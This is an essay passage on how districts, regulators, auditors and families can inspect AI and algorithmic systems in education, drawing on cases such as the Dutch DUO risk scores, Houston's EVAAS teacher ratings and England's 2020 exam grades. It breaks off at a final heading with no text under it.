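The example district could start with three clauses. A lawyer would need to adapt them, and the numbers are only suggestions.

> **Records.** The District owns the record of every student message, reply, filter action and alert. Each entry shows the time, the alert score, and the versions of the model, system prompt and alert rules in use. The Vendor keeps entries for 24 months and exports them in a common format within five school days of a request.

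With this clause, the district could look up an old reply when a parent complains, and check whether false alarms are more common for students with disability plans. If staff learned of a student's disclosure some other way, they could look up the score the tutor had given it. The district would also have to protect a large store of children's private messages, and should limit who can open it.

> **Changes and testing.** The Vendor gives ten school days' notice before changing the model, system prompt, filters or alert rules, and provides the old and new versions in test accounts. The test accounts behave like student accounts, accept automated queries, and let the District change any student attribute the product uses. Test alerts go to an inbox the District chooses. For an urgent safety fix, the Vendor gives notice within one day.

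Staff could compare feedback with the disability plan switched on and off, and send invented disclosures to both the old and new versions of the system. If the new version caught all 200 messages, the district could be about 95 percent confident that it missed fewer than 1.5 percent of messages like those. To rule out a miss rate of one in 500 with the same confidence, the district would need about 1,500 messages without a miss. These results would hold only if the invented messages resembled what students write.

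> **Audit and suspension.** The District may appoint an independent auditor, bound by confidentiality, once a year and after any serious incident. The Vendor gives the auditor the system prompt, the code that inserts student details, the filter settings, the alert rules, the internal test results and access to relevant staff. If the tutor fails a standard listed in the contract, the District may suspend the affected function at once and pays nothing for it until it passes a retest.

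The auditor could trace how the product uses a student's plan status and compare the vendor's internal results with its public claims. Several districts with the same clause could appoint one auditor and split the cost, and the vendor might prefer one shared audit to a separate audit for each district.

This clause binds only the vendor. The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) observes that federal contractors can be responsible for meeting requirements even when they do not control the underlying model, and may depend on its provider to tell them about changes and incidents. The tutor's vendor is in the same position. If the auditor suspects that a difference in feedback comes from the model's training, the district can examine the training data only if the developer agrees.

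## Inspection by regulators and public auditors

The district's three clauses bind only the vendor, while a law can bind the developer too. A law can also apply to a vendor that would never have signed the clauses, because a public body with the right powers does not have to negotiate for access.

A vendor's reasons for not publishing its system prompt and alert rules hardly apply to disclosing them to a regulator or public auditor whose officials would break the law by passing them on. Privacy International, a campaign group, has proposed, as a fallback, an oversight body with full access to the system and a duty of confidentiality.

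A regulator can also compare vendors. If an AI tutor raises false alarms about 4 percent of students with disability plans in a year, a district has no way to know whether that is unusual. A regulator could find out by demanding the same figure from ten vendors. With the right powers, it could also combine the vendor's alert logs with the district's list of plans to measure how often the tutor raises false alarms about these students, which neither the vendor nor the district can do alone.

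Most families could never do any of this, even where parents have a right to see their own child's records.

### What the EU AI Act lets a regulator see

The Act's main inspection powers apply to high-risk systems. The example tutor is probably not one, so suppose the vendor also sells a tool that marks exams. The regulator for that tool is a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products on sale comply with the law. The amended text published by Osborne Clarke sets out in Article 74 what this authority can demand:

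1. The vendor must give it full access to the documentation and to the datasets used to train, validate and test the system, as far as the authority needs them for its work. The authority may get this access remotely. It could check, for example, whether the test essays included any by students who were still learning the language.
2. The authority can see the source code only if it makes a reasoned request and meets two conditions. It must need the code to judge whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems. It must also have exhausted the tests and checks that the vendor's data and documents allow, or found them insufficient.
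3. If the authority cannot finish its investigation because it lacks information about the developer's general-purpose model, it can turn to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The AI Office can enforce access, and must pass on whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

The third power (in Article 75) deals with the gap that the district's contract left open. The authority must keep everything it receives confidential.

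Article 74 does not mention system prompts or model weights. Because a prompt is text, a regulator could call it documentation and ask for it immediately. A vendor might reply that the prompt is part of the source code, which the regulator could request only after trying every other way to check the system.

Under Article 73, a vendor must also report a serious incident to regulators within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a marking tool that unlawfully discriminated against disabled students could qualify. While investigating, the vendor must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. This rule is valuable with AI products because even a well-meant change to the prompt could make the fault impossible to reproduce.

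Article 77 covers public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as an equality commission. If the commission suspects that the marking tool discriminates, it can ask the market surveillance authority for any information or documentation that exists under the Act and that it needs to do its job. The authority must grant access, getting the material from the vendor or the school if necessary. The commission is entitled to a machine-readable copy in accessible language.

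### What the 2026 amendment changed

The route through the market surveillance authority is new. Before Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act, Article 77 let rights bodies request documentation but did not name that authority as the source. An equality commission with few technical staff may welcome the authority's help, but it now also depends on how quickly the authority acts. The law requires only that the authority act "without undue delay".

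The amendment also makes the AI Office solely responsible for supervising companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model, with some exceptions that do not include education. The AI Office would therefore supervise the developer if it sold an exam-marking tool directly to schools, but a national authority would supervise the vendor if it built the same tool on the developer's model. The school stays under the national authority in both cases, unless it belongs to the same undertaking as the company.

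For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can:

- order a company to give access to its system and explain it
- order the company to keep relevant data and documents
- appoint independent experts and auditors
- impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate.

It must publish its decisions on non-compliance and name the company, while protecting confidential information. A school could therefore learn which product had failed.

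None of this will help a school much before the end of 2027. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that it moved the start of the duties for high-risk systems in education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The timeline also gives a date in August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which matters for products that public schools already use. Nobody yet knows how willing national authorities will be to demand a vendor's datasets, or how many will have staff who can examine them.

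### The Information Commissioner's audits in the UK

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audited 28 education vendors during 2024 and 2025, all with their agreement. According to the ICO (2026), their products included safeguarding tools, classroom apps, behaviour management platforms and the systems in which schools keep student records. The ICO checked how the companies handled children's data but did not set out to test whether their products taught well or caught disclosures of abuse.

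Many of the failings had the same origin. Data protection law distinguishes a processor, which uses data on someone else's instructions, from a controller, which decides for itself why and how to use them and has more duties. Most vendors thought they were only processors for the schools. Almost 70 percent were also controllers, because they used children's data for purposes of their own, such as developing products. Amanda Leiu, in *ICO spotlight on Edtech*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, gives the shares:

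| Failing | Share of vendors |
|---|---|
| Records of how they used data were incomplete | Almost 90 percent |
| Privacy information was not detailed enough | Around 80 percent |
| Impact assessments lacked detail | Around 80 percent |
| Could not show how children's privacy had shaped the product | Nearly 80 percent |
| Did not document data breaches properly, or followed the wrong reporting procedure | Over 70 percent |
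| Contracts with schools lacked detail or required terms | Around 70 percent |
| Set no clear limit on how long they kept data, or kept them too long without good reason | Around 70 percent |
| Impact assessments lacked proper oversight | Around 70 percent |
| Had not properly considered whether they needed all the data they collected | Almost 50 percent |
| Did no meaningful checks on their subcontractors | Around half |
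| Had carried out no impact assessment | Over 40 percent |
| Lacked proper authorisation for subcontractors, or did not tell schools about changes | Around 30 percent |
| Did not regularly review their privacy information | More than 25 percent |

The figures on impact assessments are puzzling. If over 40 percent of vendors had no assessment, the 80 percent whose assessments lacked detail must either include some of those vendors or be 80 percent of only the vendors that had one.

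The percentages do not show how serious some of the cases were. Several vendors used children's data to train AI features. One had created anonymised profiles of pupils and sold them to education researchers. Another held data that it called anonymised but that could still be linked to individual children. Leiu also reports cases in which a subcontractor's terms allowed it to keep children's data for AI training, which a school could have missed even if it had read its own vendor's contract carefully.

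The ICO also found good practice, particularly in information security. The British Educational Suppliers Association, which represents vendors, emphasised this in its response to Schools Week's *Ed tech companies used pupil data without telling schools*, and said the sector was willing to work with the regulator and improve.

The audits produced 596 recommendations, about 21 for each vendor. The ICO says that vendors accepted and implemented 98 percent of them. Leiu describes the 98 percent only as accepted, and adds that the ICO is still asking the 12 highest-risk vendors for evidence that they have made the agreed changes. The figure is therefore safer to read as a rate of agreement. Even so, 28 companies agreed to correct several hundred faults, which no single school could have achieved by complaining.

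### What consent and confidentiality cost

Section 146 of the Data Protection Act 2018 lets the ICO carry out compulsory audits, but it mostly audits by consent. This is arguably sensible, because a company that has agreed to an audit is more likely to explain its systems and disclose problems unprompted than one that expects a fine, and its staff will probably answer faster. The ICO's power to compel an audit also gives companies a reason to agree to one.

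The results are harder to generalise because vendors had to consent. Schools Week cites a government estimate of up to 1,200 active education technology businesses in England, so the ICO looked at roughly one in forty. A vendor that knows its records are poor has a reason to decline, so the failings could be more common among the vendors the ICO didn't look at. But the ICO may also have approached the vendors that worried it most, which would have the opposite effect.

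The confidentiality of the vendor reports does more harm to schools. The ICO's published report covers the sector as a whole, and each vendor received its own confidential report, according to Freeths' *The ICO's EdTech audit*. The ICO (2025) withheld the names of the companies audited in 2024 and the outcomes when somebody asked for them. Jen Persson, who runs the campaign group Defend Digital Me, told Schools Week that schools would be "none the wiser" about which products had been breaking the law. A school that uses one of the 28 products cannot tell whether the vendor did well or badly, so it has no way to know whether it should check its contract.

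Privacy International's proposal has the same weakness if the duty of confidentiality covers the findings as well as the evidence. An oversight body can protect a system prompt and still publish the product's name, the version it tested and the result. The ICO was more open about a public body when it released the results of its compulsory audit of the Department for Education. IAPP's *ICO releases Department of Education audit results* reports that the department had not given data protection priority and that it accepted all 139 recommendations. More than 60 percent of them were urgent or high priority.

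The audits may have a more lasting effect through legislation. The government plans a statutory code on children's data in digital systems used in education, and Leiu expects the ICO's findings to inform it. A code would apply to vendors that never agreed to an audit.

### Student data in New York City's schools

A public auditor can also inspect the institution that buys the products. The New York State Comptroller, an elected official whose office audits public bodies, examined how New York City's schools protected student data between 2020 and 2025. The audit, published in 2026, names the body it criticises, unlike the ICO's reports on individual vendors.

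Chalkbeat's *State audit slams NYC schools for lack of student data privacy oversight* (2026) reports that the school system, which has nearly 900,000 students, had no complete list of the software its schools used. After hackers broke into PowerSchool, a student records product, officials had to contact schools individually to find out which were affected. Four were, with over 3,000 students and 317 staff. The auditors also surveyed schools about electronic reporting systems other than the two central ones. Of the 528 schools that answered, 218 reported using at least 70 different applications, which is apparently their combined total.

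School officials objected that they vet vendors centrally so that schools use only approved products. The auditors replied that even with central approval, the school system did not know which schools used which products or whether those products held sensitive data. The auditors were right, because a list of approved products shows only what schools may use, and someone investigating a faulty AI tutor needs to know which classrooms have it.

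The audit also found failures in the school system's own procedures, which the law firm Tully Rinckey summarises in *Are You at Risk?*. Of 141 incidents involving breaches or unauthorised releases of data between January 2023 and February 2025, the school system reported 67 to the state late and notified families late in 16. About 43,600 of its 161,337 employees had not completed the annual privacy training in 2024. GovTech reports that notification delays ranged from one day to 460 days.

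Although the auditors had legal authority, Tully Rinckey reports that some of their requests for documents took more than five months and that they waited two months for meetings. A district investigating a missed disclosure of abuse could not wait that long. The school system accepted most of the recommendations but rejected changes to its internal audit process, and the comptroller's office plans to check progress after a year.

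Such checks can show how little has changed. In 2023 the same office criticised how New York City agencies, including the Department of Education, governed their use of AI. A 2026 follow-up found that the city had only partly carried out the office's recommendations, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city had published preliminary guidance on generative AI and begun assessing risks, but the assessments were voluntary and agencies reported their own AI tools. The city still had no complete inventory and no formal way for the public to raise concerns. Its technology office pointed to a record number of tools in its latest annual report.

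The comptroller can publish criticism, but the City Council had to pass a law to require a new body. The law gave the city until June 2026 to set up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which would analyse agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and take complaints from the public. By August the budget included six posts for the office, but City Hall had announced nothing more about its work.

Neither audit tested an AI system, but both are relevant to the district's tutor because inspectors cannot examine a product that the institution does not know it has.

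### The Dutch student grants

DUO, the Dutch public agency that pays student grants, ran the system that caused the harm. Students who live away from their parents receive about €200 a month more. Between 2012 and 2023, DUO used risk scores to help choose which students claiming the higher grant to check, to see whether they really lived away from home. The scores were based on type of education, age, and distance from the parents' address, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024). Vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents got higher scores. Investigators then decided whom to visit.

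None of the three facts is about ethnicity, so an inspector could have read the whole formula without seeing the discrimination. Some of the people affected did notice it. DutchNews.nl's *Student finance body ignored signs of ethnic profiling* (2023) describes a student whom DUO accused of fraud in an email it also sent to 29 other students. Most of the recipients had an ethnic minority background. The student's lawyer, Rudolf van der Ham, persuaded a judge that the student did not have to repay the €10,000 DUO demanded. Van der Ham also asked DUO for the risk profile and says he never heard back.

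After journalists reported on the pattern, the education minister stopped the use of the algorithm and commissioned an investigation from PwC, an accounting firm. PwC concluded that DUO's system had indirectly discriminated against students from ethnic minorities, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). At that point there were still no hard figures, and investigators had worked from surnames and estimates, as Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) notes.

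DUO therefore asked Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, for data on where grant recipients and their parents were born. The office provided totals for groups of students in five years between 2014 and 2022, without telling DUO any individual's origin. Algorithm Audit, a non-profit investigating on DUO's behalf, could then compare how the checks were distributed among the groups.

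*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) uses the data for 2014 and 2019, which cover 298,882 students. It also tests a method that needs no data on origin, in which a program sorts students into clusters with similar characteristics and finds the cluster that the risk score treats worst. That cluster had more vocational students, more who lived near their parents, and more aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50. This fitted what the national statistics showed about students with a non-European migration background. An auditor without sensitive data could use the same method to find a group to investigate, but would still need something like the national statistics to learn about the origins of the students in it.

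The statistics also showed that, even among students with a low risk score, those of non-European descent received more visits. The investigators' own choices, rather than the algorithm, may explain this, and an audit of the score alone would have missed it. An audit of the district's tutor could make the same mistake if it counted the alerts but didn't check which ones staff followed up.

The Dutch cabinet apologised in 2024. That November, Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* called the system discriminatory and criticised the lack of any judicial investigation into the discrimination. PONT Data&Privacy reports that DUO had never evaluated how well the algorithm worked. Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports that a state commission on discrimination and racism advised the government to stop data-driven profiling in public services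 altogether.

Schools could copy the arrangement with the statistics office. The vendor would send its alerts to a public body, the district would send its list of disability plans, and the public body would return only totals to both. This would work best across a whole state or country, because in a district with forty students on such plans, a table of totals might easily identify one of them.

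### Proposals for a law on AI in education

The regulators and auditors in these cases worked under general laws on data protection, discrimination or public administration. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states that is separate from the EU, is considering a legal instrument specifically for AI in education. Its members' education ministers welcomed the idea in September 2023. Havinga, Holmes and Persson (2024), in *Regulating the use of artificial intelligence systems in education*, made the case for it in a preparatory study. (Persson is the same campaigner who criticised the ICO's secrecy.)

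Havinga and colleagues argue that children need separate treatment because harm in childhood can last a lifetime, and because most children must be in education and cannot freely refuse a product their school uses. Existing laws cover privacy and bias in general but rarely take account of either fact. The study also finds no robust, independent evidence at scale that AI systems in education are effective or safe. Most research measures whether a tool raises test scores in one setting, and rarely examines effects on students' mental health or on relationships between teachers and students. Companies have claimed to detect autism with 96 percent accuracy or to predict pupils' mental health, but according to Havinga and colleagues, nobody audits such systems as educational tools.

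This is a better argument for a new kind of inspection than for more of the existing kind. The ICO could have cleared all 28 vendors on data protection without learning whether any of their products helped a child. Under the AI Act, a regulator can demand the test results for an exam-marking tool, but an AI tutor that gives bad hints would probably fall outside the high-risk rules.

Havinga and colleagues compare educational AI with medicine, where a product goes through staged trials of safety and effectiveness before patients can use it. They acknowledge that bad drugs sometimes get through. The comparison supports testing an AI tutor before thousands of children use it. But a vendor can change the model behind a tutor overnight, whereas a medicine normally keeps its formula after approval. A regulator that approved the tutor would also have to decide which changes require a new trial,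 and have a way to find out when the vendor makes such a change.

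## Rights of students, parents and teachers

In the Dutch student grants case, people whom DUO accused of fraud noticed a pattern before any public body had investigated it. This is a good argument for giving access to the people a system assesses or monitors, who often know things nobody else does. A student whose message about suicide set off an alert may be the only person who knows that she was summarising a novel. These people also have more reason to look for mistakes, because the mistakes harm them. Even if a vendor's tutor raises only one false alarm for every 500 students, the family of the flagged student will want to know what happened.

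The law gives students, parents and teachers some access, mostly to a person's own data. They have much weaker rights to see the rules a system applied or to check that an explanation is true.

### Education records in the United States

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), a 1974 federal law, lets parents inspect their child's education records at any school that receives federal education funds. The right passes to the student at 18 or on entering college. The school has 45 days to comply. Parents can also ask the school to correct a record they consider inaccurate or misleading. If it refuses, they can have a hearing, and if they lose, they can add a statement to the file.

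Under FERPA, an education record is one that relates directly to a student and is maintained by the school or somebody acting for it. The US Department of Education reads this broadly. In rejecting the claim that "gender plans" for individual students fall outside FERPA, it told schools that parents may inspect all information directly related to their child, apart from certain exceptions in the law. The California Department of Education's *Further Update Regarding FERPA* (2026) took up a similar question about plans that schools keep apart from a student's main file. On the federal department's reading, a school could not easily exclude chat logs just because a vendor stores them, though neither department was writing about software.

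VKTR, a trade magazine, argues that FERPA applies to a record whether a person or an AI system created it. That seems right for an alert, which names a student and goes to a staff member who acts on it. It is less clear whether FERPA covers chat logs. In *Owasso v. Falvo* (2002), the US Supreme Court suggested that a school "maintains" a record when it keeps it in something like a filing cabinet or a permanent database. A vendor that deletes chats after a day could argue that it doesn't maintain them. Charter Data Privacy's *Jurisdictional Research*, an anonymous set of legal notes, says it is unsettled when an AI-generated profile of a student becomes an education record.

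Even on a generous reading, FERPA covers only student records. The tutor's alert threshold and system prompt are not about any one student, so FERPA gives parents no right to see them, nor does it require the school to explain why the tutor sent an alert. Parents can't sue under FERPA, as the Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), and can only complain to the Department of Education. Clarke (2026) criticises two further gaps. The "school official" exception lets a school share records without parents' consent with a company that does work for it, and FERPA doesn't protect data once students' identities have been removed.

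State laws on automated decisions might eventually give people more rights. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that covered decisions about access to education and gave people a statement of reasons and the chance to correct wrong data and appeal, but the legislature postponed it. California adopted rules in 2025 that include access to information about automated decisions, but they bind businesses, not public school districts. A family would have to check which laws are in force in its state and whether they apply to public schools.

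Public-records laws can give access to information that is not about an individual child. A parent or journalist could ask the district for its contract with the vendor, its correspondence about faults, or the number of alerts in a year. In *What Educators Need to Know About FERPA, Public Records, and AI Privacy*, davidpblross notes that communications about public business are public records in California, and warns educators that this may matter for what they type into a chatbot. But a district can only hand over records it has, and many of these laws protect trade secrets. Teachers in Houston encountered both limits.

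### The teachers who could not check their scores

Between 2011 and 2015, the Houston Independent School District rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, statistical software from the company SAS. According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, the software compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, and sorted teachers into five ratings. Teachers who scored below −2 received the lowest rating. The teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between scores of −2.01 and −1.99, but they produced different ratings.

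From 2012 to 2014, student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district added low teacher scores to its reasons for not renewing contracts and aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. It fell far short of that goal, reporting that between 20 and 25 percent of those teachers left in each of three years.

Nine teachers and their union sued their school district in 2014 over scores calculated by SAS software. SAS treated its code as a trade secret, and Education Week notes that the district, like the teachers, could not see how SAS calculated the scores. The district did not check the scores or pay anyone else to check them. It refused repeated public-records requests, saying the information was secret and not in its possession. Teachers received a general description of the method and a list of the students the software had linked to them.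 Their expert had much more access to the code than any teacher would get but still could not reproduce the scores.

A teacher who found a mistake might not have been able to get it fixed. The district explained that recalculating one score meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would cost extra and might change every other teacher's score. The court called this a "house-of-cards fragility". If each score depends on all the others, a teacher can't verify her own score without the data behind everyone else's.

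The Houston court compared the case with one about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. They could not have their urine samples tested independently because the samples no longer existed. An appeals court had ruled that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, required a chance to test the evidence. The Houston court thought teachers facing dismissal needed the same chance. The district objected that this would put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. The court answered that SAS could keep its secrets, but the district should then stop using them to make "high stakes employment decisions".

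The ruling is narrower than is often assumed. The court let the claim about fair procedure go to trial but did not decide it. The district won on every other claim. The court rejected the argument that the scores were an irrational way to judge teachers, holding that the Constitution permits governments to use "blunt tools". It also defined accuracy as correct calculation with the right data, which left aside whether a correctly calculated score reflects good teaching.

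The two sides then settled. According to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them. It also paid $237,000 in legal costs and set up a panel that included teachers to discuss appraisals. The union expected this to end the practice because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. So the teachers got rid of the system but did not get to inspect it.

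A student could not easily make this argument, because it depended on the teachers' legal interest in keeping their jobs. But the Supreme Court has held that a public school must give a student some kind of hearing before suspending them. A suspension based on an AI alert might therefore raise the same problem, though a conversation with a counsellor almost certainly would not.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

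In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives everyone a right to a copy of the data an organisation holds about them, normally within a month. For automated decisions, Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what that phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone company refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not be relied on to pay. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had weighted certain facts about her equally. It also sent her a score that showed very good credit, which did not fit the refusal. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had not explained enough, but the authority responsible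 for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had complied, even though the agency had told CK nothing more.

CK went back to court, and an expert listed what she would need, including her data, the formula, the value the agency had given to each factor, and the ranges within which different facts counted the same. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true.

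The EU court did not simply adopt this list. It said that CK had a right to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy this right, but it might be enough to tell her how much different facts about her would have changed the result. This is a sensible standard for most people, who would learn more from "one more correct answer would have given you a pass" than from a page of code, but it is less useful to someone who suspects that the explanation is false.

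Under the court's ruling on trade secrets, a company that wants to withhold information because it contains a trade secret or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see. The court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A vendor can therefore still withhold an alert threshold from a parent in some cases, but it can't make that decision alone.

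The right to an explanation is clearest for decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A school will say that its tutor only sends alerts and that a staff member decides what to do, but whether this argument succeeds may depend on how much the staff member really decides. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. The right therefore probably applies more clearly when an administrator suspends every student who scores above 0.9 than when a counsellor reads the conversation and sometimes dismisses the alert.

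Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a separate right to ask the school for a clear explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the output of a listed high-risk system, even if it isn't fully automated, and must significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A student who failed an exam marked with AI could probably use this right once the Act's duties for education apply in December 2027. The parent of a student flagged by the tutor probably couldn't, since safeguarding alerts are not among the listed uses. Article 86 also doesn't entitle anyone to the data, code or test results needed to check the explanation.

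In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a change that could narrow the right of access. Organisations could refuse a request, or charge for it, when a person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Under the existing rules, as the EU court has read them, people don't have to give a reason for their request. If a parent asked for an AI tutor's logs to challenge a suspension, a school that didn't want to search for them might call the request abuse because its purpose goes beyond data protection.

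### Pupils' records and the 2020 exam grades in England

In England, a parent's rights depend partly on the type of school. At a school maintained by the local authority, parents have their own right to see their child's educational record within 15 school days. This right does not apply at private schools or at academies, which are state schools outside local authority control and make up most English secondary schools. Data protection law applies to all schools, but it gives the right of access to the child. A parent can use that right on behalf of a young child, while an older child can make the request themselves or object to a parent's request.

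The largest test of these rights came in the summer of 2020, after the pandemic had closed schools and the government had cancelled exams. The exams regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to adjust the grades teachers proposed. The model was not AI, as Ofqual (2020) stressed in its privacy statement, but it decided the results of hundreds of thousands of students in a way few could check.

For each subject, a school sent the exam boards the grade it thought each student would have achieved, and a ranking of its students from strongest to weakest. For most entries, the model then worked as follows:

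1. It took the spread of grades that the school's earlier students had achieved in that subject.
2. It moved the spread up or down according to how this year's students had done in previous exams or tests, compared with earlier years.
3. It laid the school's ranking over the adjusted spread and gave out grades in order.

Suppose a school had never had an A* in physics, and this year's students had similar earlier results to previous ones. The model might predict no A*, in which case the top-ranked student would not get one, however good her work was. (Ofqual treated subjects with few entries at a school differently.)

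Tes (2020) reports that the process changed 41.3 percent of A-level grades, lowering 39.1 percent and raising 2.26 percent. Most of the lowered grades fell by one, but Research Professional News (2020) adds that 3.3 percent of grades fell by two and 0.2 percent by three or more. Teachers' grades were generous overall, which gave Ofqual a real problem to solve. Without the adjustment, A and A* grades would have made up 37.7 percent of the total instead of 27.6 percent.

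Individual students could do little with their rights. The ICO's *Can I access information about my exam results?* says that students may ask for information about their performance, including their teachers' assessments. But the ICO's *Guidance for teachers and schools on students' access to information* says that if a student asks before results come out, the school can wait to answer until 40 days after the results or five months after the request, whichever is sooner. A student could lose a university place in that time. Her own file would not have been enough to check her grade anyway, because the grade also depended on her classmates' ranks and on the results of students she had never met. The Houston teachers had the same difficulty.

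It was also unclear whether students had the stronger rights that apply to automated decisions. Ofqual's privacy statement said that the process had automated elements but was not solely automated, because teachers supplied the rankings and exam board staff reviewed the outcomes. Computer Weekly reports that the ICO then repeated Ofqual's position that no automated decision-making took place when the model was applied. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found this hard to reconcile with the privacy statement. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, a review of the grading in all four UK nations, found limited human review of individual results before results day. For many students, it seems nobody checked whether their particular grade made sense.

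Students and schools objected loudly, and on 17 August, four days after the results, the government agreed to give each student the higher of the school's grade and the model's. Its announcement, *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*, said that the system had produced "too many inconsistent and unfair outcomes". Taylor (2020), Ofqual's chair, apologised for the anguish caused and accepted that relying on schools to appeal against wrong grades had burdened teachers.

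The regulators had checked for unfairness between groups, and their analyses showed that the gaps did not widen, according to a review by the Office for Statistics Regulation. Within hours, however, students found that their own grades were far below their teachers' predictions. In the same review, the Office says it was predictable that the public would focus on such cases, and that the checks should have included them.

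### The dispute over the confidentiality agreement

Most students could not have assessed the model's statistics, so they depended on experts who could examine the model and speak freely. The Royal Statistical Society had worried in advance that Ofqual's advisers included too few independent outsiders, and had offered two of its Fellows. In a letter of 14 August to the Office for Statistics Regulation, the Society's president and vice-president, Ashby and Witherspoon, said that Ofqual would consider the two only if they signed a confidentiality agreement. The Society accepted that advisers should not give a running commentary or reveal data about schools, but it thought the agreement went much further and would stop them from discussing the choice of model for years, and the Fellows never joined.

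Ofqual (2020) replied on 21 August that this was wrong. The agreement covered only confidential information shared within the group, so that members could speak openly and see sensitive analyses. Anyone could comment on the details of the model once Ofqual had published them, which it did on results day. Ofqual also published the agreement and said it was exploring how to give researchers secure access to the whole data set.

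Three days later, Ashby and Witherspoon (2020) replied that their concern was how Ofqual's decisions had been made, including how much grade inflation to allow and how to weigh that against other aims, rather than the published model. The Society believed that a member who described those discussions within five years would break the agreement if Ofqual had left them out of its publications. It had also asked whether anyone would take minutes that the public could request, so that dissenting views would be on record. It waited 51 days for a reply, which it said did not answer the question.

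On this account, both sides could be right about the text of the agreement. Members could have criticised the formula, but they might not have been able to tell students why Ofqual chose it over the alternatives. The Society's objection matters more for students, because the failings that angered them came largely from those choices. Nobody can know whether the two Fellows would have changed anything, but the Office for Statistics Regulation concluded that there had been limited professional agreement on the methods and that a wider range of technical challenge might have helped.

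### Teenagers as auditors

Students can also test a system together, without waiting for anyone to give them records. Researchers have tried this in workshops.

*Youth as Peer Auditors* (Morales-Navarro, Kafai and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-week workshop in which 13 students aged 14 and 15 built small machine learning applications and audited one another's. The researchers interviewed the students before and after the workshop and gave them systems to examine each time. Afterwards, all of the students could identify biases and infer the data or design problems behind them.

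In *Learning AI Auditing* (2025), Morales-Navarro, Gan and colleagues had 14 teenagers of the same age audit a product they knew, the generative model behind TikTok's tool for making video filters. The teenagers chose what to test, then collected and analysed the results. They looked at age bias, which professional audits seldom cover. The researchers then ran their own analysis to check the teenagers' work. The two groups' counts of how often the model changed a person's apparent race, gender or age differed slightly, but their conclusions were similar.

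In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025), Solyst, Peng and colleagues asked 17 teenagers to look for problems in image generators, image search and search suggestions. The teenagers drew on their hobbies, identities and knowledge of current trends to find problems that adults could easily have missed.

These studies are small, and researchers helped the teenagers. The systems they audited let anyone type in a request and see the result, and none was a product that their own school used to mark or monitor them. Still, a class could probably compare a tutor's feedback under different student profiles. Alerts are harder to test, because a student who types an invented disclosure into a real account may frighten staff or get into trouble. The test accounts in the district's contract would solve this if the district let students use them under supervision.

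### Group bias, other people's data and gaming

Critics of individual access are mostly right that one family's records can't reveal bias between groups. Pooling records helps only up to a point. Suppose 50 families share records of false alerts, and 30 of the students have disability plans. This could indicate bias, or the families of students with plans may just be more organised. The group also doesn't know how many students with and without plans never set off an alert. The families still have grounds to demand a proper audit, but an audit of groups can miss serious errors in individual cases, as the 2020 grades show.

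Access to records can also expose other people's information. A student may tell an AI tutor about a friend's eating disorder, and the friend's privacy matters as much as the student's. FERPA lets a parent see only the parts of a shared record that are about their own child. In the EU, a court or data protection authority can look at the other people's data and decide what to release. This is slower, but it allows someone to check a score that depends on that data.

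A parent who asks to see a safeguarding alert may be the person the child is afraid of. UK law lets a school withhold information about suspected abuse from a parent if releasing it would not be in the child's best interests. FERPA has no comparable general exception, although a court order can remove a parent's right of access. A district should decide how to handle such requests before it turns the alerts on.

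Gaming was also a worry in 2020. Forbes Solicitors' *Covid-19* (2020) notes that Ofqual feared students and parents would use data requests to find out provisional grades early, and that some might put pressure on teachers. The existing exemption dealt with this by delaying answers until after results were released. Delay would not work for the tutor's alert rules, because they stay in use and some students would try to get around them. A parent can, however, see the message that set off one alert without seeing the whole list of rules. The risk of gaming justifies limits on what each person sees, but it is a poor reason to refuse to discuss an alert that has already gone out.

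### What the parent of a flagged student could obtain

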